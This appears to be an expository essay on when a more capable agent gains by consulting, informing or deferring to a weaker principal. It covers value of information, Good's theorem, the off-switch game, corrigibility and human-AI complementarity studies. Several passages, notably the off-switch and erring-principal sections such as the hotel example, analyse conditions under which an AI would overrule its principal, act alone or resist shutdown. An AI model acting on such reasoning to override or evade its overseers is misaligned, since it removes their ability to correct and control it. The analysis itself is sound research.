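# Incentives for a far more capable agent to keep engaging with a weaker principal

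## Consulting, informing and acting alone: the choice defined

When one party acts on behalf of another, economists call the first the agent and the second the principal. A lawyer acts for a client, and a manager acts for the shareholders. Ross observed in *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973) that the arrangement is very old. For some questions, it exists because one party has better information than the other. That party is usually the agent, as when people go to a doctor because the doctor knows medicine.

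Once it has the job, an agent that knows more, reasons better, works faster or has more power than its principal may gain nothing by going back to ask, report or get permission. In that case it does better to act alone or walk away. But it may also gain a great deal by going back, because the principal often knows something the agent doesn't, starting with what the principal wants.

Suppose an agent runs the dam on a reservoir above a town, and the town council is its principal. The arithmetic is the same whether the agent is an engineer, a firm or a computer program. The agent reads the forecasts and gauges and knows how much water the dam can withstand, while the council knows what the residents would mind losing. Some nights the decision is a yes or no on whether to open the spillway, the channel that lets surplus water out. Over a season the decision is what level to keep the reservoir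 at, since a full reservoir protects the town against drought and a low one leaves room for a flood.

Suppose a storm is coming and opening the spillway would flood the riverside meadow. The agent can *consult* the council by asking whether anyone would mind losing the meadow this week and letting the answer affect what it does with the gates. It can *inform* the council that the storm will arrive by midnight, which may lead the council to change what it does, for example by moving the sheep. It can *defer*, letting the council's decision stand even when the agent would have chosen otherwise. It can *act alone*, deciding without the council's answer or against it. Or it can *disengage* and stop dealing with the council altogether.

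These options overlap and can be combined. An agent consults without deferring if it hears the council out, gives the answer some weight and opens the gates anyway. It can also defer without learning anything. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a model of a robot and a human, the robot can tell the human what it would like to do and then wait for a yes or a no, which combines informing and deferring.

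### Four ways to be ahead

"More capable" can mean better informed, better at reasoning, faster or more powerful, and a party can have any one of these advantages without the others.

Medicine is the standard example of an agent who knows more than the principal. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, wrote that the doctor's superior knowledge is the basis of the relation with the patient. But that knowledge is of medicine, and doctors seem to be poor at guessing what their patients care about. For *Mind the gap* (2018), researchers asked urologists to estimate how much weight men with localised prostate cancer gave to different considerations when choosing a treatment. The urologists did not do significantly better than people from outside medicine who had never met the patients and knew only their ages. That sample was small, but a larger, nationwide survey in Taiwan, reported in *Truth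 Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care* (2015), found that nearly 90% of cancer patients favoured supportive care at the end of life, while only 15.8% of their physicians believed that they did.

A doctor probably can't correct for this just by leaning further towards comfort without asking the patient, because the error doesn't always run in the same direction. In *Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions* (2026), a study of metastatic pancreatic cancer, clinicians' preferred treatment mostly matched the wishes of patients who went on to choose drug treatment for the cancer, but matched much less often when patients wanted supportive care alone, which fits the Taiwanese pattern. Yet *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* (2023), a review, found that patients generally put more weight on health benefit than physicians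 did and would accept more risk of side effects to get it. A fixed correction would help some patients and harm others, so the doctor has to ask each patient.

Reasoning ability is separate from information. A chess coach and a pupil see the same board, but the coach finds a win that the pupil misses. The pupil's opinion of the position is of little use to the coach, even if it is sincere.

Speed is separate from both. Anti-lock brakes release and grip many times a second, far faster than a driver's foot can move, but they don't detect where the driver wants to go. When an agent is much faster than its principal, stopping to ask can lose time that matters, just as the car would keep sliding while the driver thought.

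Power determines whether an agent can act against a refusal. A removal man with all of a family's furniture in his van could do them a lot of harm without knowing anything they don't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also separate power from reasoning. They think it would be irresponsible for a driverless car carrying an unaccompanied toddler to show the child a big red off switch, but say this argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

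The agent at the dam is ahead of the council in all four on most matters. It knows less than the council about one thing, what the residents would mind losing, and that gap gives it most of its reasons to consult the council.

### Expected utility and the price of asking

To compare asking with not asking, the agent needs a way of ranking choices whose results it can't be sure of. The usual one is expected utility. Give each possible outcome a number, its utility, that measures how much the decision-maker prefers it. Weight each number by the probability of that outcome if one takes the act, and add up:

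$$EU(A)=\sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of a walk with a 60% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella has utility 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has utility 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. If the utilities were instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for staying dry without it, the order of preference would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, and the walker should leave it. The right choice therefore depends on how much better one outcome is than another, not just on how the walker ranks them. An agent can also maximise expected utility without being selfish, for example if its only concern is the good of the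 town.

Here is the spillway decision with some invented utilities, which measure how things turn out for the town:

| | Residents would not mind losing the meadow | Residents would mind |
|---|---|---|
| Open the spillway | 10 | 0 |
| Keep it shut | 6 | 6 |

The 6 allows for the strain on the dam and the chance of damage later in the storm, which the agent has already worked out from the forecast. If the agent puts the probability that residents would not mind at 0.7, opening the gates has an expected utility of 7 and keeping them shut has 6, so an agent acting alone opens them. If it asks first, and the council answers correctly, it opens the gates in the 70% of cases where that is harmless and keeps them shut in the rest, for an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. Decision theorists call the gain of 1.8 the value of information. But the water rises while the council confers.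 If that delay lowers utility by 1, asking has an expected utility of 7.8 and the agent should ask. If it lowers utility by 2, asking has an expected utility of 6.8 and the agent should open the gates now.

The basic comparison is between the expected utility of engaging, minus whatever utility the agent gives up to engage, and the best it can expect without engaging. The same comparison applies when the agent informs or defers, but the gain from informing comes through what the council does, and the gain from deferring comes through whose choice stands. The comparison also covers disengaging. Ross's model requires the agent's expected utility from its fee to reach some minimum, which the market might set. That minimum is an outside option, meaning what a party gets if it stops cooperating, and an agent that expects less than this from the council has no reason to stay.

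Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied the comparison to LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to make calendar entries. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment, then did nothing, asked, or acted without asking. Horvitz plotted the expected utility of each option against that probability, and the lines crossed at two thresholds. Doing nothing was best below the lower threshold, acting was best above the upper one, and asking was best in between. LookOut was hardly more capable than its user, but the method doesn't depend on which of them is more capable.

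At the dam, let *p* be the probability that residents would not mind the agent opening the gates. Opening them is worth 10*p* and keeping them shut is worth 6. If asking reduces the payoff by 1, it is worth 10*p* + 6(1 − *p*) − 1, or 5 + 4*p*. The agent should therefore keep the gates shut without asking if *p* is below 0.25, open them without asking if *p* is above about 0.83, and ask if *p* is in between. If asking reduces the payoff by 2, the agent should ask only when *p* is between 0.5 and about 0.67. If the reduction is 2.4, the agent does at least as well by deciding alone, whatever the value of *p*.

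The probability itself moves as evidence comes in. Suppose that a camera at the dam can show whether there are vans on the meadow. Out of 100 nights like this one, residents have something to lose there on 30, and vans turn up on 24 of those. On the other 70 nights vans turn up 14 times. If the agent sees vans, it is on one of 38 nights, of which 24 are nights when residents would mind, so the probability that they would mind goes from 30% to 63%. This is Bayes' rule:

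$$P(\text{mind}\mid \text{vans})=\frac{P(\text{vans}\mid \text{mind})\,P(\text{mind})}{P(\text{vans})}=\frac{0.8\times 0.3}{0.38}\approx 0.63$$

Now *p* is 0.37 and the agent should still ask, at a cost of 1. If it sees no vans, *p* rises to 56/62, or about 0.90, and it should open the gates without asking. Good evidence about what the principal wants can replace asking, and Horvitz used the wording of emails in this way. The council's answer is also evidence, and the agent updates on it by the same rule.

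The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and sets out four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that share no common scale, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. The lack of a common scale could well be a problem at the dam. If a drowned meadow and a safer dam can't be measured on the same scale, nobody can fill in the table above.

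### Wanting the same thing

The table listed only the town's utilities, and the agent used them as its own. This assumes a common payoff, meaning that the agent and the principal have exactly the same goal. The agent doesn't have to know what that goal is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, for example, assume a robot that aims only at what is good for the human but is unsure what that would be.

Without a common payoff there is bias, the distance between the actions the agent and the principal want in the same state of the world. Suppose the agent wants the water at 11 metres and the council wants it at 13. If the council would also choose 11 after seeing the forecast, the bias is zero and the two only had different information. If the council sees the forecast and chooses 12, while the agent knows everything the council knows and still wants 11, the bias is one metre. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell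 and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant, Sally, who likes money but doesn't want a job she can't handle. If her true ability is *t*, she would most like the employer to believe that it is *t* + *b*, where *b* is her bias.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that an agent with the same incentives as its principal can still do what the principal does not want, because the two have different information. For example, an agent devoted to the town might flood the meadow on the day of the fair because no one mentioned the fair. LaCroix also notes the converse from economic theory, that a principal with the same information as its agent can in principle write a contract that gets the agent to serve it even though their goals differ.

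### Three bodies of theory

Principal-agent theorists ask how a principal can get a better-informed agent to serve it. In the basic model, the principal sets a fee that depends on the result, anticipating that the agent will pick the act that is best for itself given the fee. Arrow divides the difficulties into hidden action, where the principal can't observe what the agent does, such as whether it watched the gauges all night, and hidden information, where the principal may see the act but can't tell whether it was the right one given what the agent knew. Ross showed that for certain utility functions, if both sides hold the same beliefs, a fee consisting of a fixed sum plus a share of the payoff gives them the same attitude to risk, so the agent chooses what the principal would have chosen. Arrow says that both sides in these models decide optimally within their constraints, so the principal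 lacks information but can reason as well as the agent.

Theorists of cheap talk study what one party can convey through messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff, bind no one and can't be checked. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford 1982) gave the standard model, in which a better-informed sender sends a message and a receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In the dam example, the agent reports the forecast to a council, which then sets the water level itself. How much such talk conveys depends on how closely the two sides' interests agree. Farrell and Rabin argue that it can be useful but doesn't reliably lead to efficient results.

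Corrigibility comes from AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford, introduced the idea in a report whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New paper* (2014). They define a corrigible AI system as one that cooperates when its makers intervene to make what they see as a correction, although a rational agent by default has reasons to resist being shut down or having its preferences changed. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. Economists mostly take the agent's preferences as given and look for a payment or a way of communicating that suits them. In corrigibility research, a designer can choose those preferences, and the question is which ones would make the agent at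 the dam keep the gates shut when the council tells it to, even when it is sure the council is wrong.

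## What a weaker principal's answer is worth

Asking the council a question pays only if some answer would lead the agent to act differently. In the first spillway example the value of information was 1.8. The general formula is:

$$V=\sum_{k}P(e_k)\,\max_a\sum_s P(s\mid e_k)\,u(a,s)\;-\;\max_a\sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

The *e*ₖ are the possible answers, the *s* are the possible states of the world, and *u*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of act *a* in state *s*. The first term is the expected utility of the best act after each answer, averaged over the answers. The last term is the expected utility of the single best act given what the agent already knows.

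In a milder storm than before, the dam can hold with its gates shut, and keeping them shut is worth 0. Opening them would spare the dam some wear and is worth 10 if residents would accept it. If they wouldn't, because the town's hay is still lying on the meadow, opening them is worth −50. The agent thinks there is a 90% chance they would accept. Acting alone, it opens the gates and expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Asking a council that always knew the truth would raise this to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

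Real councils make mistakes, so suppose this one is right 80% of the time, whether or not residents would accept. The chance that it says yes and residents would accept is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, and the chance that it says yes and they would not is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. Opening after a yes therefore contributes 7.2 − 1 = 6.2. For a no, the same chances are 18% and 8%, so opening would contribute 1.8 − 4 = −2.2, and the agent keeps the gates shut and gets 0. It expects 6.2 in all, compared with 4 if it opened regardless of the answer, so the council's answer is worth 2.2.

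### Why a free answer doesn't hurt

The 6.2 and the −2.2 add up to 4, which is what the agent expects if it opens the gates whatever the council says. Asking lets it keep the 6.2 and swap the −2.2 for 0. More generally, an agent that chooses now picks one act to cover every possible answer, while an agent that waits can pick a different act for each. It could still pick the same act every time, so it can't expect to do worse by waiting. If *f*(*a*, *k*) is what act *a* contributes when the answer is *k*, then

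$$\sum_k\max_a f(a,k)\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_k f(a,k)$$

and the two sides are equal when one act is best whatever the answer.

The statistician I. J. Good published this proof in a three-page note in 1967. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability that uses more evidence, if each probability is correct relative to its own evidence. Good replied that a coherent bettor expects to do at least as well with the extra evidence as without it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician, and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rely on the same result in the off-switch game.

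Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* sets out several of the theorem's conditions. One is that asking must not change the thing one is asking about. His example is a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is. At the dam, a question about the meadow might start an argument that leaves residents minding more than before. The agent must also expect to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act, so an agent that expected to misread the answer could sensibly prefer not to hear it.

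The theorem also depends on which version of expected utility the agent uses. It fails in evidential decision theory, where an act is worth more if it is a sign of good outcomes, even if it doesn't cause them. Skyrms shows this with a variant of Newcomb's problem. A player can take just an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A fairly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she expected the player to leave the transparent one. Before the player chooses, she offers him a look inside the opaque box. An evidential decision theorist would refuse, because after looking he would take both boxes whatever he saw, and taking both is a sign that the opaque box is empty.

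### When an answer is worth nothing

An answer adds nothing if it only repeats what the agent knows. Suppose the agent has polled the residents, and the poll is right 80% of the time, so the agent already expects 6.2. A councillor has seen the poll and repeats its result, misremembering it one time in twelve. He is right 75% of the time, but the agent has the poll itself and learns nothing from him. His report is a garbling of the poll, meaning that one could produce it by adding random errors to the poll without looking at the town again. Give each state a row and each report a column, and the garbling is a matrix product:

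$$\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}11/12&1/12\\1/12&11/12\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}$$

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that a source is at least as useful as any garbling of it in every decision, whatever the payoffs. He also proved, for cases with two possible states, that if one source is at least as useful as another in every decision, the second is a garbling of the first. Sherman and Stein extended this equivalence to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953) removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*.

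The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) point out that a less accurate source is not always redundant. Another councillor has never seen the poll but talks to residents at the market. She too is right 75% of the time, less often than the poll, but her mistakes are independent of the poll's. If the agent asks her, it should keep the gates shut only when she and the poll both indicate no. Her different evidence raises its expected utility by 0.35, from 6.2 to 6.55.

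The agent has to know which councillor it is talking to. If it mistook the one who repeats the poll for an independent witness, it would open the gates whenever the poll pointed to no and he misremembered it as a yes. Its expected utility would then fall from 6.2 to about 6.02, so it would do better not to ask him.

An answer can also be informative but worth nothing because it can't change the agent's choice. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* gives an example in which two states are equally likely, the agent earns 1 for guessing the right one, and it has a test that is right three times in four. A second, independent test of the same kind is worth nothing. If the two results agree, the agent is surer of the guess it would have made anyway, and if they disagree, the states are equally likely again, so it loses nothing by keeping its first guess.

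The same thing happens to the council's answer as the agent at the dam learns more about the residents:

| Agent's probability that residents would accept | Acting alone | With an 80%-accurate answer | With a perfect answer | Accuracy an answer needs to change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 6.2 | 9 | 64% |
| 95% | 7 | 7.1 | 9.5 | 79% |
| 99% | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 95% |

If *p* is the agent's probability, the accuracy in the last column is *p* / (*p* + 5(1 − *p*)), where 5 is the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. When the agent is 99% sure, a no from the 80%-accurate council lowers its probability only to 96%. Opening the gates is the better choice above 83%, so the agent would open them whatever the council said. The council's answer is now worth nothing, even though the council is as reliable as before. Even a perfect answer is worth only 0.5.

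These figures are for an agent that is free to ignore the principal's answer. If asking meant having to obey, the agent that is 99% sure would expect 7.82 instead of 9.4, so it would do better not to ask.

A very confident agent can still have reason to ask someone much less reliable if the rare mistake would be bad enough. If flooding the meadow against the residents' wishes were worth −500 instead of −50, an agent that was 99% sure would expect 4.9 from acting alone and 6.92 after asking the same 80%-accurate council.

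### The cost of asking and of waiting

Good's theorem applies when getting the evidence has a negligible downside, but at the dam the water keeps rising while the agent waits. Suppose each minute of waiting makes the outcome 0.05 worse for the town, whichever way the decision goes. When the agent is 90% sure, the council's 80%-accurate answer is worth 2.2, so asking is worthwhile if the council replies within 44 minutes. At 95%, the answer is worth 0.1, so the council must reply within two minutes. At 99%, even a perfect answer must arrive within ten minutes.

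A faster agent also loses more by waiting for the council's answer, even though the water rises at the same rate. An agent that takes an hour over each decision gives up one decision by waiting an hour, while one that takes four seconds gives up 900, unless it can do other work while it waits. The fast agent can't refer every decision to the council, because at a minute per question, the council would need fifteen hours to answer the questions from one hour of the agent's work.

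The agent therefore has to ration its questions. *CONTRA* (2026), a method for coding agents, does this by looking for choices that would make a real difference to the program, partly by running code. It then uses the conversation history to judge which of those choices still need the user's input. This screens out both kinds of worthless question, those that couldn't change the choice and those the agent can already answer.

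### Questions of fact and questions about what the principal wants

The formula treats an answer about rainfall and an answer about hay in the same way, but the agent's lead affects them differently. Better gauges make the agent surer about the rainfall, so the council would have to be more accurate for its answer to be useful. The council probably also based its view of the storm on a forecast the agent has read, so its answer is close to a garbling of what the agent already knows. Better gauges don't give the agent any information about the hay, and the council's evidence about the hay is mostly its own. An agent can erode that advantage too by watching the residents for long enough. What it should do once it has nothing left to learn from them is a separate problem.

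Software commissions show how much even strong agents still have to find out from a client. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The coding agent gets an incomplete request, questions a simulated client who has the full requirements, and then builds the software without further help. A separate run quizzes the agent on what the client wants. The best of nine frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 87.5% on the quiz and delivered software that passed every test in 67 of the 100 tasks. Across the nine models, quiz and delivery scores correlated at 0.89. This is consistent with understanding the client being important to delivery, but better models may simply be better at both.

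Li and colleagues put the questions before the work because clients may be unavailable during a long project. Asking early seems practical, since in the real conversations where clients revealed further requirements after the initial request, an average of 69% of those requirements came out in the first quarter of the exchange. However, the simulated clients were better informed than most real ones, and a second AI system checked their replies.

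A principal's message can help even if it contains no fact or preference that the agent lacked. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) analysed 162 messages from a person steering coding agents through a project to make low-level programs run faster. Every large gain followed a question that directed the agent to a different part of the system or challenged a limit the agent had claimed, and none followed a message that supplied missing information. The simplest version of the theory implies that these questions are worthless because it assumes that the agent has already thought through everything it knows, which real agents haven't done. Skyrms shows that Good's result still holds when the agent learns just by thinking, as long as it trusts the change of mind in advance, so a prompt to think again can have value in the same sense as new information. However, the study covered only one project, and the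 agent might have found the same improvements if anyone, or a timer, had prompted it to keep looking.

### Whether people still add accuracy to AI systems

How much a weaker party adds depends on how far its information overlaps with the stronger party's. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, build a model around this. A human makes a decision after hearing from an AI system, and both draw on a common pool of evidence. The marginal value of the AI's signal is the value of having both signals minus the value of the human's alone. Turned round for an agent that consults a human, it becomes

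$$v(H\mid A)=v(A,H)-v(A)$$

where *A* is what the agent knows and *H* is what the human knows. This can be close to zero when *H* is valuable by itself, if *A* already covers it. It can also be larger than *v*(*H*). If a disease is very rare, for instance, neither the doctor's evidence nor the AI system's may be enough to justify treatment, while the two together are.

In the model, people also tend to count shared evidence twice, as the agent did when it treated the councillor who repeats the poll as an independent witness. If the human and the AI system share a lot of evidence, the human should decide alone until the system does better alone, and the two should never work together. If they share little, there is a long period, as the system improves, in which they do better together. The system alone eventually does best, because it keeps improving while people keep misusing its advice.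 That last result need not apply to an agent that combines the answers itself, since an agent that weighed a free answer correctly would never do worse for hearing it.

In some experiments, asking people improved the results. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI system with a search engine check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. It was right 87.7% of the time. The people they recruited were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the researchers kept the AI system's verdict where it was confident and used the people's vote on the 280 sentences where it wasn't. On those 280, the AI system was right 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%. With equal stakes on both sides, an independent answer can overturn the agent's choice only if it is more reliable than the agent on that case, and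 the people met this condition on about a seventh of the sentences.

The gain was small for the effort. Rating all 280 sentences five or six times each, at about 25 ratings an hour, takes people roughly 60 hours and corrects a net total of about 30 verdicts, or two hours per correction. The researchers also picked the confidence threshold from among the best performers on the same data, which probably inflates the result a little, although a range of thresholds beat the AI system alone.

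Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, with 416 human raters and 3,957 questions about topics such as deception and unsafe actions by AI systems. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of the questions and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, so a perfect method for choosing between them would have reached 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing, and even the best routing rule for each was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than relying on the better of the two sources. They chose tasks on which the AI systems they screened scored below 70%, which leaves people more room to help than easier tasks would.

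So people still have knowledge that these systems lack, but the systems are poor at recognizing when this is the case. This affects the value of asking, because an agent that can't distinguish its mistakes from its successes can't tell which answers to act on.

Both studies also found that the wrong kind of help can make people's answers less useful. In one arm of the experiment by Shi and colleagues, Gemini broke each question into parts and filled in most of them for the rater. Overall accuracy was higher than without help, at 64.5%, but on the questions Gemini got wrong it was 21.8%, compared with 36.2% without help. The helped raters' answers were less useful to Gemini because they repeated more of its own view. This comparison between groups doesn't prove that the help was the cause, but Jain and colleagues also saw people rely too much on the AI system when it showed them its verdict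 and confidence. When it showed only search results and quotations, the accuracy of the combined system rose to 91.3%. An agent that wants an independent opinion should probably share its evidence but withhold its conclusion until the person has answered.

### How often deployed agents ask

The best records of how often agents ask for clarification come from two studies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and their results conflict. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 sessions and found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and found that Claude Code asked in only 3.0% to 3.2%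 of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. These developers are early adopters and may not be typical, which could account for some of the difference.

By Claude's own classification, 35% of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague request. So about half were questions about what the user wanted, and a principal's answers to those should stay valuable longest. In another 12%, Claude asked for passwords or other access because it lacked the power to proceed, not the knowledge.

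None of this shows that the agent asks because it gains by asking. Harder tasks leave more undecided, so the value of information predicts more questions on them. But Anthropic also trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, which could produce the same pattern even if Claude never weighs whether a question is worth asking. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments.

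Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, with corrections, rejections or reports that something had failed. The agent asked a question in 3% of turns, which suggests that it asks too seldom. But some of those complaints were about bugs that no question would have prevented, and questions also take up users' time. A better test would record how sure the agent was before each question and what it would have done without an answer, then check how often the answer changed its choice.

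## The off-switch game: when letting the principal decide pays

An agent can ignore advice it asks for, but when it defers it must accept the principal's decision, so it has more to lose from a principal who makes mistakes. Yet Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small game to prove that an agent which wants only what is good for its principal can't lose by deferring to one who chooses correctly, however confident the agent is in its own plan.

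The agent has one plan and moves first. It can carry out the plan without giving the principal a chance to object, which for a robot might mean disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can announce the plan and wait, and then the principal either allows the plan or switches the agent off. Let *U* be what the plan is worth to the principal compared with doing nothing, so that switching off is worth 0. The principal knows *U*. The agent has only a probability distribution over it, because the authors assume that people can't write down in full what they want. Both sides get the same payoff:

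| Agent's move | Principal would allow the plan | Principal would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the plan and wait | *U* | 0 |
| Act | *U* | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, stress that the game fits any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to a human, even without a literal switch. At the dam, the agent might plan to open the spillway, and waiting would mean telling the council its plan and letting the council's decision stand.

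### Why waiting can't lose

Let *G* be the plan's expected gains, meaning the probability that *U* is positive times its average value when positive. Let *L* be the expected losses, meaning the probability that *U* is negative times the average size of the loss. If the agent acts, it expects *G* − *L*. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it waits, a rational principal allows the plan when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so the agent expects *G*.

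The incentive to wait, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

$$\Delta=G-\max(G-L,\,0)=\min(L,\,G)$$

Neither *G* nor *L* can be negative, so Δ can't be either. Δ is strictly positive when both *G* and *L* are, which happens whenever the agent thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. If the plan looks good on balance, the agent would otherwise act, so waiting avoids *L*. If it looks bad on balance, the agent would otherwise switch off, so waiting gains *G*.

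In the milder storm at the dam, opening the gates was worth either 10 or −50, and the agent was 90% sure residents would accept it. *G* is therefore 9 and *L* is 5, so Δ is 5. If the agent is 99% sure, *G* is 9.9, *L* is 0.5 and Δ is only 0.5. Δ keeps shrinking as the agent becomes more confident, but reaches zero only when the agent is certain.

The proof depends on the principal's choice being connected to *U*. Suppose lightning decides whether the agent stays on, and the plan goes ahead with probability *q* whatever it is worth. Waiting then has an expected utility of *q*(*G* − *L*), which is never more than the larger of *G* − *L* and 0, so the agent has no reason to leave itself exposed to the lightning. By contrast, a stop from a rational principal is evidence that the plan is bad, and an agent that wants what the principal wants would rather not carry out a bad plan.

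Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also explain why designers of AI systems had tended to overlook this. The standard model of an agent planning over time assumes that the agent can never learn more about its goal. Uncertainty about the goal then makes no difference to behaviour, because the agent does best by treating the average of the possible goals as the real one. An off switch in a principal's hands breaks that assumption, because the agent learns something about the goal when the principal presses it.

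### How the incentive shrinks as the agent learns

Suppose the agent's beliefs about *U* follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. If *μ* is positive, then with a rational principal

$$\Delta=\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)-\mu\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and *Φ* is the area under it to the left of that point. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the first term is 0.704 and the second is 0.309, so Δ is about 0.40. Here are the results for three levels of uncertainty, all with a mean of 1:

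| Standard deviation | Chance that the plan is harmful | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 1 | 1.396 | 0.396 |
| 1 | 16% | 1 | 1.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 1 | 1.004 | 0.004 |

Cutting the standard deviation to a quarter cuts Δ to about a ninetieth. Δ also falls as the mean moves away from zero in either direction, because the agent is then surer of the right choice. So by the theorem, a far better informed agent has a reason to wait, but that reason may be tiny and easily outweighed.

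### What the result assumes

The proof requires the principal to choose correctly. The principal and agent must also share a common payoff, since an agent with a bias might lose from a stop that was right for the principal, and the principal must know at least as much as the agent about what the plan is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an example with a perfectly rational principal in which always waiting is not the best policy, because each side has information that the other lacks. Getting feedback must not reduce the payoff, and the game must last a single round, in which the agent can learn more about *U* only from the principal's choice.

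In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) points out that the agent must also meet the conditions of Good's theorem, such as being certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can reasonably refuse free evidence, because the evidence might mislead it. The same is true of some agents with imprecise probabilities. Neth thinks designers might want such agents, since many people are averse to risk and ambiguity. He also doubts that any real system could be certain of updating correctly, because exact updating is computationally intractable.

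### A principal who makes mistakes

Start with the simplest kind of error, where the principal makes the wrong choice with a fixed probability *ε*, whatever is at stake. Waiting is then worth (1 − *ε*)*G* − *εL*. If the plan looks good on balance, waiting beats acting when

$$\varepsilon<\frac{L}{G+L}$$

In the Gaussian example, an agent whose belief about the action's value has a standard deviation of 2 should wait as long as the principal errs less than about 22% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1 the limit is about 7%, and with 0.5 it is about 0.4%.

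Neth adapts an example from Stuart Russell to show how small an error rate can make deferring the worse choice. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. He believes the booking is worth something between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 40, while deferring to Alice has 40.5 if she never errs. If she gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking.

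At an error rate of 2%, the chance that Alice wants the hotel after she says no is only about 16%. But booking it gains her 45 on average if she does want it and loses her only 5 on average if she doesn't, so booking after a no has an expected utility of about 2.8, and Rob would rather overrule her. Deferring to her has an expected utility of 39.7, compared with 40 for asking her and then booking anyway, which is the same as not asking. Good's theorem still holds, because Rob loses nothing by hearing her answer unless he must obey it.

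Neth accepts that Rob can reasonably book on his own estimate of Alice's wishes if he began with sensible beliefs. But the game was meant to make agents safe when nobody could specify human preferences correctly, and specifying the right starting beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard. Once the principal can err, the agent's deference depends on those beliefs. Neth's objection seems right to me as a limit on the guarantee, though it doesn't establish how often a reasonably well-designed agent would fail to defer.

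Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model of error, in which the principal mostly goes wrong when little is at stake. The probability that the principal allows the plan is

$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where *β* measures how unreliable the principal is. At *β* = 0 the principal never errs, and as *β* grows the choice approaches a coin toss. If *β* is 1, the principal wrongly allows a plan worth −3 about 5% of the time, but wrongly allows one worth −0.5 about 38% of the time. For Gaussian beliefs, the authors show that

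$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here *π*′ is the slope of *π*, which measures how closely the principal's choice follows the plan's worth, and *C* is the event that the principal overrides the agent's best guess. The first term is what the agent gains because those overrides depend on the plan's worth, and the second is what it would lose if they were random.

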